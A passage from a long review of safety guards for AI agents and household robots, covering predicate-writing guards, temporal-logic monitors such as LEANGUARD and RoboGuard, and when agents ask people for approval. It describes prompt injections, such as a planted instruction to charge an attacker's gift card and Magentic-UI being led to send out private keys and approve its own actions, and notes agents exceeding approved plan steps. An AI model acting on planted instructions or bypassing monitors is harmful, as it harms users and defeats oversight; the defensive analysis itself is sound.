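Now suppose a resident left the fork in the microwave before the robot arrived. The door is closed, so the camera cannot see the fork, and the robot's record of its own actions does not mention it, so the list of contents is empty. In Python, `any` returns false for an empty list, so the guard allows the action. The code has run as written, but it has treated the microwave as empty because the robot has not seen anything inside. A safer predicate would allow a third value, "unknown", and make the robot open the door first.

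### What the memory keeps

RoboSafe adds new cases to its long-term memory as it works, but only if their predicates run without an error. This keeps out code with misspelled names or missing fields, but doesn't show that a predicate is correct. The microwave function above would pass the filter even after allowing the robot to switch on a microwave with a fork inside. A predicate that labels safe actions unsafe and unsafe actions safe would also pass, as would one that classifies every cup as a hazard.

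The RoboSafe paper describes the generated logic as usually "already correct and executable", but the update tests only whether it is executable. A stored mistake can also spread to new predicates, because the model uses retrieved cases as examples when it writes them.

Testing for correctness would require a person's judgment or a reliable record of what happened next. Such a record is hard to get for a blocked action, because nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm. If the guard wrongly stops a robot from picking up a cup, the stored case doesn't show the mistake.

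### Results in a simulated household

Most of the evidence on RoboSafe comes from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. It has 300 hazardous tasks with detailed instructions and 300 safe counterparts. One hazardous task is to pour water on a laptop, and its counterpart is to pour water on a houseplant. Another 100 hazardous tasks have more abstract wording, and 50 *long-horizon* tasks combine several jobs with a safety requirement, such as turning off a burner within two steps. GPT-4 generated the tasks and people reviewed them.

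The simulator cannot represent every outcome. For example, it has no "wet" state, so it cannot register damage from spilled water. Yin and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 to judge whether a plan would accomplish its task, and its judgments agreed with people's in 90% to 92% of cases. The benchmark hides the contents of closed containers from the agents, so the problem of the unseen fork can arise here too. Without a guard, none of the nine agents that Yin and colleagues tested with GPT-4 refused more than 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks.

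In the RoboSafe paper's tests, three agent designs based on GPT-4o carried out an average of 84.11% of the detailed hazardous tasks without a guard and 4.78% with RoboSafe. Success on safe tasks fell from 96.22% to 89.00%, a modest drop compared with the reduction in hazardous tasks carried out.

ThinkSafe was the closest competitor on hazards. It is apparently a filter that Yin and colleagues had tested, in which a language model inspects each planned step and stops the robot if the step seems unsafe. ThinkSafe reduced the hazardous tasks carried out to 7.56%, nearly equal to the other guard's result, but only 24.11% of safe tasks still succeeded.

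RoboSafe did much less well on the long-horizon tasks, where it raised the share with a safe plan from 10.00% to 36.67%, or about 18 of 50. The temporal predicates helped, since ThinkSafe reached only 6.00%.

RoboSafe's results may well be somewhat weaker elsewhere. The starting cases in its memory came from the same benchmark as the test tasks. Its developers also chose λ and the guard's model by comparing scores, apparently on the test tasks, since the scores for the chosen settings match those in the main results. The physical trials covered only two tasks on a small robot arm.

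*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested RoboSafe and five other guards on the same benchmark, using the safe tasks and hazardous instructions rewritten to get past an agent's own refusals. The agent again completed the smallest share of hazardous instructions with RoboSafe, 5.75% compared with 47.74% without a guard. But RoboSafe also intervened in 91.00% of the safe tasks, and the share that the agent completed fell from 64.77% to 11.33%.

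That result is very different from the 89.00% in RoboSafe's own evaluation. The difference may come partly from the implementation, because the benchmark used a different agent set-up and lists RoboSafe as a text-only guard, whereas the original RoboSafe describes the scene from camera images.

The gap also looks less surprising when measured per action instead of per task. The safe tasks have about five steps each. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1.5% per action would interrupt about 7% of these tasks, roughly the loss that RoboSafe's developers found. Interrupting 91% of them would take a rate of about 38% per action. A guard that checks every step needs a very low false-alarm rate, and a change of model or scene description could easily raise it. Anyone who adopts RoboSafe should measure this rate with their own agent before relying on the published one.

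### How long a check takes

The RoboSafe paper reports a time of 0.15 seconds with the guard and 0.13 seconds without it. It defines this as the time for "verification and action execution" and does not say that it includes the call to the guard's model. The measurement probably leaves that call out, because a large vision-language model would need far more than the added 0.02 seconds to describe a scene and write predicates. The added time is more plausibly the time needed to run code that the model has already written.

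Wang and colleagues measured 22.81 seconds of guard time per safe task, excluding the agent's planning and the simulator. With about five steps per task, that is between four and five seconds per step.

### Rules written by hand

A developer can avoid the model's delay, and some of its errors, by writing the rules in advance. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this purpose. A rule names the event that triggers it, the predicates to check and the response. One of their rules for the household robot has these parts:

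```
trigger pour
check   !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the robot is about to pour something, the guard looks up the target in a list of objects that are allowed to get wet. The list includes houseplants but not laptops, so the guard stops the robot before it pours water on a laptop. A rule can also have the guard ask the user for confirmation, run a prepared action or make the agent's model reconsider. A rule with several predicates takes effect only when all of them are true, whereas RoboSafe acts when any one is true.

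In AgentSpec's original evaluation, the robot carried out no hazardous tasks in any of SafeAgentBench's ten categories, and success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But the developers wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks. The evaluation therefore shows that AgentSpec's language can express rules against known hazards, but does not show that the rules cover hazards the developers had not considered. Later tests by other researchers found far weaker protection.

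| Guard and test | Hazardous tasks completed, without → with guard | Safe tasks completed, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, its developers' test | 0–79% by category → 0% | 59% → 54% |
| AgentSpec, RoboSafe's developers' test | 84% → 66% | 96% → 91% |
| AgentSpec, test by Wang and colleagues | 48% → 36% | 65% → 64% |
| RoboSafe, its developers' test | 84% → 5% | 96% → 89% |
| RoboSafe, test by Wang and colleagues | 48% → 6% | 65% → 11% |

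The agents and instructions differ between tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable. In both later tests, AgentSpec preserved most safe tasks but missed many hazards. RoboSafe blocked most hazards in both of its tests, but its effect on safe tasks ranged from mild to severe. Both guards did better overall in tests run by their own developers, so the independent test deserves more weight.

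A language model can also write AgentSpec's rules. OpenAI's o1 model wrote ten rules for the household robot after being given 25 of 250 hazardous scenarios as examples. Of the cases these rules flagged, 95.56% were risky (precision), and the rules caught 70.96% of all risky cases (recall).

The model writes these generated rules before the robot starts work, so a person can first read ten rules and correct the bad ones. RoboSafe's model writes new predicates before each action, so nobody can review them, but they can take account of details that a fixed list leaves out.

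Other systems limit what the model or learning program may invent. *AutoSpec* (2026) learns rules from records of earlier runs but builds them only from a fixed library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain. People can test each predicate once, and the program learns how to combine them. *LabGuard* (2026) translates written laboratory rules into a fixed format and then into programs that monitor a robot. Its developers tested it only in simulation and leave the link between predicates and their sources to future work.

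### Code for records, a model for conversations

Some of the facts needed to check a customer-service agent's actions are in databases, and others are in the conversation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a guard that checks the two kinds differently. Before the agent goes into service, a language model reads the company's policy and writes code to check the facts in databases, along with yes-or-no questions to check the rest.

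Suppose an airline's agent proposes to cancel a booking. Code can calculate whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Whether the customer confirmed the cancellation depends on the conversation, so a separate model called Kev estimates the probability that they did. The guard treats the cancellation as unconfirmed only if that probability is 5% or less. If the guard finds a violation, it discards the proposed cancellation and sends the agent an explanation of what was wrong.

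The guard gives the agent two chances to revise such a call, then lets the final proposal run without a check. A crash in the guard's code counts as "no violation". These choices keep the agent from getting stuck, but they also let it carry out an error if it persists. Yang's AgentTrust instead sends an action for review when the guard fails.

The results are mixed. The developers ran each task three times and counted the tasks that an agent solved all three times. On telecom tasks, all eight agents improved, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On airline tasks, four of six improved and two got worse. On a third set, which had no written policy, all nine agents improved, by between 0.1 and 9.6 points, but the number of tasks solved at least once fell for five of them.

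Even the telecom gain depended on which model played the customer. It appeared in the main experiment, where GPT-4.1 played the customer, but disappeared when another model took that role (a change of −1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.9 to +4.4).

Most of the guard's benefit seems to have come from the code. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on the airline tasks was 50% without the guard, 57.1% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. This was a single run of 50 tasks, so the difference between 68% and 72% is two tasks. For another agent, rechecking every call without judging it helped as much as the full guard did, so the benefit may have come just from a second attempt.

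Task success is also an indirect measure of a guard. The developers labelled 260 proposed changes to airline records, of which 101 were wrong. Kev's answers to the questions caught 32 of the wrong changes and flagged two of the 159 correct ones. Not counting anything the code might catch, that is a miss rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

The guard could not have avoided many of these misses with the questions it had. Of the 101 wrong calls, 42 violated nothing the questions check, because the questions cover the company's policy and not what the customer wanted. The deletion in the branch example could pass such questions for the same reason.

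### Exact code, uncertain facts

The computer evaluates a generated predicate exactly, but a "safe" result can still be wrong because a model wrote the predicate and may also have described the scene. If the model describes a steel fork as plastic, a correct rule about metal will allow the action. If it writes a rule about sharp objects when the danger is metal, an accurate description will not help. A proof that the guard always enforces its rule (discussed in the next section) would correct neither error.

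A model that judges an action in words can state the right rule and then misapply it, as happened with the nurse's database. Code removes this source of error. It also records the test and its inputs, so a person investigating a fire can see whether the rule or the description was wrong. But the record helps only after the event, and a precise result can make people trust the check more than they should.

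*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* points out that even a perfectly implemented checker can give a false sense of safety if someone has forged the state it checks. The survey recommends recording where each fact came from and comparing facts across sensors and over time. A vision model's error has the same effect as a forgery, and these comparisons could also reveal some of those errors.

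The code must also handle missing facts explicitly. JevAct's developers found that their model had turned the troubleshooting step "enable roaming" into a test that passed if the customer was not travelling, so it could pass even though nobody had asked the customer. They added an instruction not to treat a condition as ruled out when nobody has discussed it, and the checklist gained a separate step to ask about travel. The microwave function needs the same correction for contents that nobody has seen.

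A guard can check for some hazards without relying on the model's description. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes such a check in Thea, a robot system. Just before the robot's base moves, fixed code measures the free space in four directions. It blocks navigation if no direction is clear and shortens a straight movement that would go too far. The robot's language model cannot skip or override this check.

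This works because a sensor can measure free space directly. The nearest equivalent for the closed microwave is to open the door and look inside before switching it on. That adds a step to every meal the robot reheats, and the guard still has to rely on a model to recognise a fork behind a bowl.

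## What can be proved about an action before it runs?

RoboSafe's predicates are ordinary Python that a model writes moments before they run, so nobody proves anything about them in advance. Developers who want a proof usually write their rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for how true-or-false facts may change from step to step. Each formula has one exact meaning, so developers can prove that a guard enforces it whatever the agent proposes, though not that it was the right formula to enforce.

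### Two household rules as formulas

The rule "the microwave is never on while metal is inside" becomes:

G ¬(*microwave_on* ∧ *metal_inside*)

G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A second rule, that the robot turns the stove off within two steps of turning it on, also has to refer to later steps:

G (*turn_on_stove* → X (*turn_off_stove* ∨ X *turn_off_stove*))

The arrow means "if … then" and X means "at the next step". The formula requires that whenever the robot turns the stove on, it turns it off at the next step or the one after. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the version used here, has two other common operators. F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later step, and *p* U *q* means that *q* eventually holds and *p* holds until then.

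Software can convert an LTL formula into an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. A monitor remembers the current state and looks up each proposed action. For the stove, it works like this:

| Current state | Proposed action | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Stove off | Turn on stove | Allows it; two steps left |
| Two steps left | Turn off stove | Allows it; stove off |
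| Two steps left | Anything else | Allows it; one step left |
| One step left | Turn off stove | Allows it; stove off |
| One step left | Anything else | Removes the action |

The monitor can check the microwave rule without any memory of earlier steps, provided it has access to the current facts. It computes whether each of the two predicates would be true after the proposed action, and removes the action if both would be.

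### The Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early monitor of this kind for robots controlled by a language model. A person writes the constraints in English, GPT-4 translates each one into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. The software then joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into a single automaton.

The monitor allows an action if the automaton can still reach an accepting state, roughly one in which the robot has broken no rule and has no required step left to do. Otherwise it removes the action. A language model then explains the violation, and the robot's model plans again with the explanation in its prompt. In one example, a robot had to deliver a book under ten constraints, including an arbitrary one that it turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book. When the robot's model proposed picking up the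 book too early, the monitor removed that action, and in the next plan the robot went to the coffee machine first.

In two sets of simulated household tests, the robot obeyed every constraint in every run and completed 98% of its tasks. When the constraints appeared only in the prompt, it obeyed them in 54% to 62% of runs.

The design nearly guaranteed that 100% of runs would be safe, because a run violated a constraint only if it entered a state that the automaton forbids, and the simulator supplied the objects' true states. The monitor also did not stop the robot from finishing its tasks, which is a more informative result. Without the expert's check, the share of safe runs fell to 84% in one set and 94% in the other, and task success fell to 76% and 88%.

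### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

A monitor that can only stop the system cannot enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider used the distinction between safety and liveness to work out which ones.

A *safety property*, in this technical sense, is a rule that a run can only break at some definite step, after which nothing can repair the violation. Write σ for a run, σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps and *P* for the set of runs that obey the rule. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ,

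σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*

In other words, every run that breaks the rule has a beginning that no continuation τ can make compliant. The microwave rule meets this condition because it is broken as soon as the microwave is on with metal inside.

"The robot eventually turns the stove off" is a *liveness property*. No finite history violates it, because the robot might still turn the stove off later. A monitor has only a finite history to check, so it can never identify a step at which the robot broke the rule. Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a system can enforce only safety properties.

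The Safety Chip partly addresses this by checking for unmet requirements when the robot tries to finish. In the book example, the robot put the book on the shelf and tried to finish, but the monitor blocked it because the robot still had to visit the television and put the mail on a table. This check prevents the robot from finishing early, but the robot could still put off the visit forever.

Adding a deadline turns the stove rule into a safety property, and a halting monitor can enforce it if the deadline counts the robot's own steps. But suppose the robot turns the stove on, walks to the fridge, and has one step left when it needs two to walk back and turn the knob. The monitor blocks every action, so the robot stands still while the stove stays on. The robot never breaks the formula because it takes no further steps.

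A deadline of two minutes would express the danger better, but a halting monitor cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the robot stops. Schneider noted this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made it precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing logins, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because it cannot prevent the tick that breaks the rule.

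The microwave is easier because it stays off if the robot does nothing. For the stove, the guard needs a way to act, such as a switch that cuts the burner. Without one, it must stop the robot from turning the stove on unless the robot can stay within reach of the knob.

Secrets are difficult for a different reason, because a monitor observes only one run, and whether a message leaks a password depends on whether a different password would have changed the message. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of sending nothing after reading a file. This would stop the agent that reads a password file and posts its contents in disguise, but it would also block every harmless message sent after a file is read.

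### LEANGUARD, step by step

Rules for agents that call software tools mostly concern what has already happened, such as whether the customer has confirmed a change. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote a monitor for such rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also write machine-checked proofs about their programs.

In the main example, a shop's agent is handling an exchange. Someone has planted an instruction in a tool's output to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card, and the agent proposes a call that would do so.

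LEANGUARD first collects trusted evidence about the call. An adapter written for the shop's systems intercepts the call, checks its arguments and takes a snapshot of the database. It uses these to derive the facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a note there claiming that the customer had already agreed would not help the call pass.

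The monitor then evaluates the call against three kinds of rules. A *permit* authorises a type of action, a *requirement* must hold wherever it applies, and a *forbid* blocks an action outright. Rules can refer to the history through the operators "previous", "once" and "since". For example, the agent must have read an order's status at least once before changing the order. With *c* standing for the call, the evidence and the history, the decision is:

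allow ⇔ (some permit holds for *c*) ∧ (every requirement holds for *c*) ∧ (no forbid holds for *c*) ∧ (no rule produced an error)

The last condition makes the guard *fail closed*, which means LEANGUARD denies the call if a fact is missing or malformed. JevAct, the customer-service guard described earlier, instead treats a crash as "no violation".

The gift-card call fails because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account. LEANGUARD returns the failed rules with a hint to ask the customer. Once the customer confirms the exchange on a trusted screen, the agent repeats the call and LEANGUARD allows it. Each confirmation can be used only once, for one exact action and its arguments. In the branch example, a rule like this would have made the agent show the user which remote branches it was about to delete.

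Lean can also search for a repair without using the language model. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes spending another 70, the search can propose 40 instead, with a proof that the policy allows the new call. The proof does not show that the user would accept 40, which depends on a separate, human-written condition defining which edits preserve the user's intent.

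### What the theorem covers

LEANGUARD proves that, for every policy and context, if the monitor returns "allow", the call satisfies the policy's meaning in temporal logic. The software runs a tool only after the monitor returns "allow". Lean checks the proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

The theorem therefore rules out bugs in how the monitor evaluates "once" or "since" or combines rules, but the rules themselves can still be wrong. A language model drafted them and people corrected them, and they cover only the parts of the written policy that can be enforced by checking tool calls. Sankar and colleagues also assume that the adapter reports the database accurately and that every consequential call goes through the monitor. The proof also does not cover how a conversation is turned into a record of consent. In the tests, a language model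 stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent wrongly, for example by leaving the customer's payment limit out of an approval.

On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, five models from the Qwen family carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without a guard, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LEANGUARD they carried out none, as the theorem implies. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent received only a denial, and to 70.9% when it also received feedback. The overall drop with feedback was small enough to be chance, but success on retail tasks still fell by 7.9 percentage points.

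The repair search ran only afterwards, on recorded denials. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to argument values, the kind an edit can fix. The search found a provably allowed edit for 88 of these, typically in two milliseconds. Nobody has yet measured whether giving agents these repairs helps them.

DTap, the other benchmark, tests agents against attacks. LEANGUARD cut the success rate of malicious instructions given directly to the agent from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of instructions planted in its data from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because the test policy let agents read data but not change it. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely need changes. The success rate of direct attacks on them fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at 75%.

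LEANGUARD allowed no tool call that changed anything in the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm came from the agent's replies to the user, which a proof about tool calls does not cover. For example, some replies gave a false bill amount or medical advice that ignored an allergy.

### Rules that a model writes for each scene

People can review a shop's policy before the agent starts work, but a robot that enters an unfamiliar building needs rules about objects that nobody listed beforehand. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which was designed for this situation.

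A designer supplies general rules in words, such as "do not harm humans", and a description of what the robot can do. As the robot works, it builds a map of regions and objects. A separate language model uses the map to turn the general rules into LTL formulas about specific regions and objects. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot prompt it to write weaker rules.

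RoboGuard converts the robot's proposed plan into a sequence of symbols and runs it through the automaton for those formulas. If the plan passes, the robot may follow it. If not, RoboGuard discards the plan and returns the safety specification instead. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output satisfies the formulas whatever plan the robot's model proposed.

In tests with attacks designed to make the robot's planner cause harm, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3% to under 2.5%. The theorem rules out any plan that violates the formulas, so the remaining failures probably came from formulas that were wrong or incomplete.

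### From words to formula to movement

Small errors in a formula are easy to overlook. To illustrate translation, Yang and colleagues turn "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" into:

¬*is_grabbed*(*pie*) U *is_in*(*salmon*, *freezer*)

The formula changes the fridge to a freezer. Under the standard reading of U ("until"), which requires its second part to happen eventually, the robot must also put the salmon away even if it never goes near the pie, whereas the English sentence only forbids something. A weaker form of "until", which the paper uses for similar rules elsewhere, avoids this extra requirement.

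In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make such errors. They had models translate English safety rules into formulas and compared each formula with a correct one. Their software converted both formulas into automata and tested whether any sequence of events satisfied one but not the other. To test later stages, they had models plan household tasks with the formulas in the prompt, then carry out tasks in a more detailed physical simulator.

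| Model | Formulas equivalent to the correct one | Plans that broke no rule | Physical runs that broke no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 73.9% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 15.4% |

GPT-5 made no syntax errors, so a monitor would have enforced even its wrong formulas. It correctly translated 99.3% of rules about the order of events, such as turning a stove off after use, but only 36.7% of rules about states that must never occur, such as the microwave rule. Some wrong formulas may not be dangerous, because they are stricter than the correct one. Newer models may translate better.

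A correct formula can still be impossible to check against a plan. For example, Zhan and colleagues give the rule that an oven must never be on near kitchen paper. A plan with the step "turn on oven" doesn't include distances, so whether it obeys the rule depends on where the objects end up. In the physical runs, robots put a phone in a sink, where it got wet, and moved a lit candle close to toilet paper.

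The last column of the table comes from different tasks, chosen for their physical hazards, so the drop from the plans to that column does not isolate the loss at that step. The robots in these tests had the rules in their prompts, but no monitor blocked actions that broke them. The results still show that a guard that checks only the plan would miss many physical hazards.

### The guarantee, applied to the microwave

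Each of these monitors guarantees that no forbidden action runs, provided that the specification is right, the guard reads the state correctly and every action passes through the monitor. In the microwave example, any of these conditions can fail.

The specification mentions only metal, so a monitor that enforces it perfectly will let the robot heat an egg in its shell, which can burst. The formula also promises too much. It states that the microwave is never on with metal inside, but a resident can put a fork in and press start, and the robot's monitor can only observe this. The rule that the monitor can enforce is narrower:

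G (*robot_starts_microwave* → ¬*metal_inside*)

As with RoboSafe's predicates, the guard's input may omit a fork behind a closed door, or its vision model may label a metal fork as plastic. A guard that fails closed, as LEANGUARD does, would treat the unseen contents as missing evidence and refuse to start the microwave. It would still let the microwave start with a mislabelled fork inside, because no fact is missing and no rule reports an error. The theorem would still hold, because it applies to the state the guard received, whether or not that state is accurate. The guard also needs a correct description of what each action does. If it lists a button as "set timer" but the button starts a delayed heating program, the guard will allow the press without checking for metal.

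Finally, the robot may have several ways to start a microwave. It could propose "turn on microwave" by name, call a "reheat" skill that presses the button as one of its steps, or send a command through a home-automation service. Schneider similarly argues that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending them, even those deep in the system. A vision-language-action model is harder still to monitor because it never names its actions. One remedy is to control the microwave's power supply with a switch that stays open until the guard has confirmed that there is no metal inside. The switch would work however the robot tried to start the microwave, and it would also prevent the resident from starting it before the check.

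## When should an agent ask a person before acting?

A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" knows whether that includes the branches on the shared server. The agent can't learn this from a sandbox, a predicate or a proof, but the user can answer in a few seconds. However, every approval prompt interrupts someone and can add to approval fatigue.

Wang and colleagues' survey of production agents found that 15 of 21 systems asked people to approve actions at runtime as of April 2026. Systems differ a good deal in what they ask about and when.

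### Four ways to involve a person

In the simplest design, the agent asks before every action. In the branch example, the user would approve the command that lists the branches, then the deletion. Nothing runs without consent, but the prompt for a risky action looks much like the harmless ones around it. A request such as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code, according to Wang and colleagues. Users can stop the prompts by clicking "always allow", but this also permits later actions they might have refused.

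Another design asks the person to approve a plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files. Before the agents start, the user gets a list of steps in plain language, edits it if necessary and presses "Accept". A step such as "delete merged branches on the server" would expose the misunderstanding before it did any damage. But a user who approves the plan hasn't approved every command, because the agent chooses the actions within each step later. Mozannar and colleagues report that agents often did more in a step than its description called for, and that they could change course after an error without returning to the plan.

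A third option is to ask only about risky or irreversible actions. This reduces the number of prompts, but a person or program must first decide which actions are risky. If a risky action is mistakenly judged safe, the agent will run it without asking the user.

Finally, the agent can run freely while a person watches and interrupts. Magentic-UI shows its browser live, and the user can pause the agent or take over at any time. This works for slow mistakes, such as searching the wrong website, but is little use against a deletion that takes less than a second. Watching also takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

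Magentic-UI combines the last three designs, and users can also set it to ask before every action.

### Magentic-UI's two stages

Magentic-UI uses two stages to decide which actions need approval. A developer first labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", so the agent asks the user first. Scrolling a page is "never", so the agent does it without asking. Clicking a button is "maybe", because a click can open a menu or submit a payment. A language model then judges whether each "maybe" action needs the user's approval.

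The labels save time because the model judges only the unclear cases. But neither the model nor the user checks an action wrongly labelled "never".

Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake login pages and web pages with planted instructions. None worked in the default configuration. With the safeguards switched off, planted instructions led the agent to send out private keys and, in another case, to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. An approval prompt only works if the agent can't answer it. The default configuration also included sandboxes and a browser without saved passwords, so the tests don't show how many attacks the prompts alone would have stopped.

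In a study with 12 users, six thought the agent shouldn't have needed approval to put an item in a shopping cart, while two wanted more prompts than were strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had requested. But five wanted more questions when a task was vague. The sample is small, but these counts suggest that users mind a question less when the agent doesn't have the answer.

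Questions can also improve the agent's work. In one experiment, a language model played a user who had a human-written solution plan for each task. The agent completed 51.9% of tasks with this simulated user and 30.3% alone, though it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. In 18% of tasks, the agent had no final answer and the simulated user supplied one, so the questions account for only part of the gain.

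### Execute, ask or refuse

Magentic-UI's guard either runs an action or asks a person about it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue in *SAFETY SENTRY* that a guard should also refuse some actions outright, because people get too many prompts if they are asked about obviously harmful actions as well as doubtful ones. Their guard, Safety Sentry, is a small language model that decides whether to execute, refuse or ask about each proposed action.

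The agent is meant to refuse actions that would be unacceptable whatever the user wanted, such as sending internal data to an outsider. It should ask when an action may be fine but the record doesn't show whether it is. Examples are a payment with no amount, a file name that matches two files, second-hand permission, or a single irreversible step with large consequences. The branch deletion would qualify because its target is ambiguous and it can't easily be undone.

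To train the guard, Chen and colleagues had an agent carry out tasks on self-hosted services, including a code server, a password manager and a health-records system. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. They also added relabelled cases from five public benchmarks. Some cases include a note about the user, which can change the right answer for the same action. The answer can be "execute" if the user has already approved such work, or "ask" if the user is cautious.

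For each action, the guard produces a probability for each of the three choices. If "refuse" has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it computes

*q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask))

and executes the action if *q* is at least a threshold τ. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.1 for refuse. Then *q* is 0.67, so the guard asks at τ = 0.68 but executes at τ = 0.5. An operator can thus make the guard more or less cautious without retraining it.

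| Result at τ = 0.68 | Main test | Email service left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Asked when it should have executed | 5.1% | 16.5% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Refused when it should have refused | 92.7% | 93.6% |

The best general-purpose model in the main test, Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly in 72.7% of cases. The comparison favours Safety Sentry, which had trained on thousands of cases labelled in the same way as the test. On the unfamiliar email service, Safety Sentry's lead was under five percentage points, and it asked more than three times as many needless questions as before. Chen and colleagues also used the test results to choose the threshold of 0.68, but a threshold of 0.65 chosen on separate data did about as well.

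The best threshold was 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. These values minimise the sum of the two error rates between "execute" and "ask". That sum treats a needless question as just as bad as an action taken without the permission it needed, which is hard to defend for a password manager.

The formula can also allow an action when "refuse" is almost as probable as "execute". If the probabilities are 0.45 for execute, 0.15 for ask and 0.40 for refuse, the guard executes the action because "refuse" is not the highest and *q* is 0.75. A better rule would account for how much damage each mistake could do.

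### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing harm that costs *L*. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the interruption costs *c*, and the harm still happens whenever the person fails to catch it. Write *d* for the chance that the person catches a harmful action. The expected loss with a question is then *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Asking is better when this is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

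*p* · *L* · *d* > *c*

An agent should ask a person before acting when the chance of harm, multiplied by its severity and by the chance that the person would catch it, exceeds the burden of interrupting them.

Suppose a deletion has a 2% chance of destroying work that would take 500 minutes to redo, and asking the user first takes 2 minutes of their time. If the user always catches the error, the question saves 0.02 × 500 = 10 minutes on average, so it is worth asking. If the user catches only 13.6% of errors, a rate the next section discusses, the question saves 1.36 minutes on average, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes. Asking saves time overall only if the user catches more than 20% of errors.

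The deletion still isn't safe, because the expected loss is still 10 minutes. The calculation shows only that asking this person is a poor way to reduce that loss. The agent could instead back up the branches first. If restoring them then took 10 minutes, the expected loss would fall to 0.2 minutes and the agent wouldn't need to ask.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the best policy as handing a decision to an expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. The model should therefore not always hand over the cases it is least certain about, because the expert may do no better on them. The survey adds that handing over is most useful before the agent commits to anything, since its actions may have side effects that the expert cannot reverse.

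*PACT* (2026), on robots that assist people, includes a simpler rule, under which the robot asks when the estimated probability of an error exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. With the numbers above, the robot would ask whenever the risk was over 0.4%. This assumes that the person's answer always prevents the error. If the person catches only 13.6% of errors, the threshold should be about 2.9%.

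Interruptions also vary in how much effort they demand from the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many questions an agent may ask and penalizes demanding or poorly justified ones more heavily. "Local branches only, or also the ones on the server?" is easy to answer, while "Approve this command?" makes the user work out what the command does. An agent can sometimes find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many failed searches an agent should tolerate before it asks a person, and whether it should keep searching while it waits.

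The inequality should not decide every case, because it would let an agent delete a colleague's branches without permission, and without asking, if the expected damage was small enough. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that a large enough benefit cannot make up for missing authorisation. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask but not act. That seems right, and it limits the inequality to actions that the user has already authorised in general terms.

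### Asking when several actions look plausible

The calculation also needs a probability of error, and language models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to set a threshold for asking that works even when the model's confidence is unreliable. The system, KnowNo, uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that produces a set of plausible answers instead of a single one.

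In one example, a user tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes up to four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the software reads the probability the model gives each option's letter.

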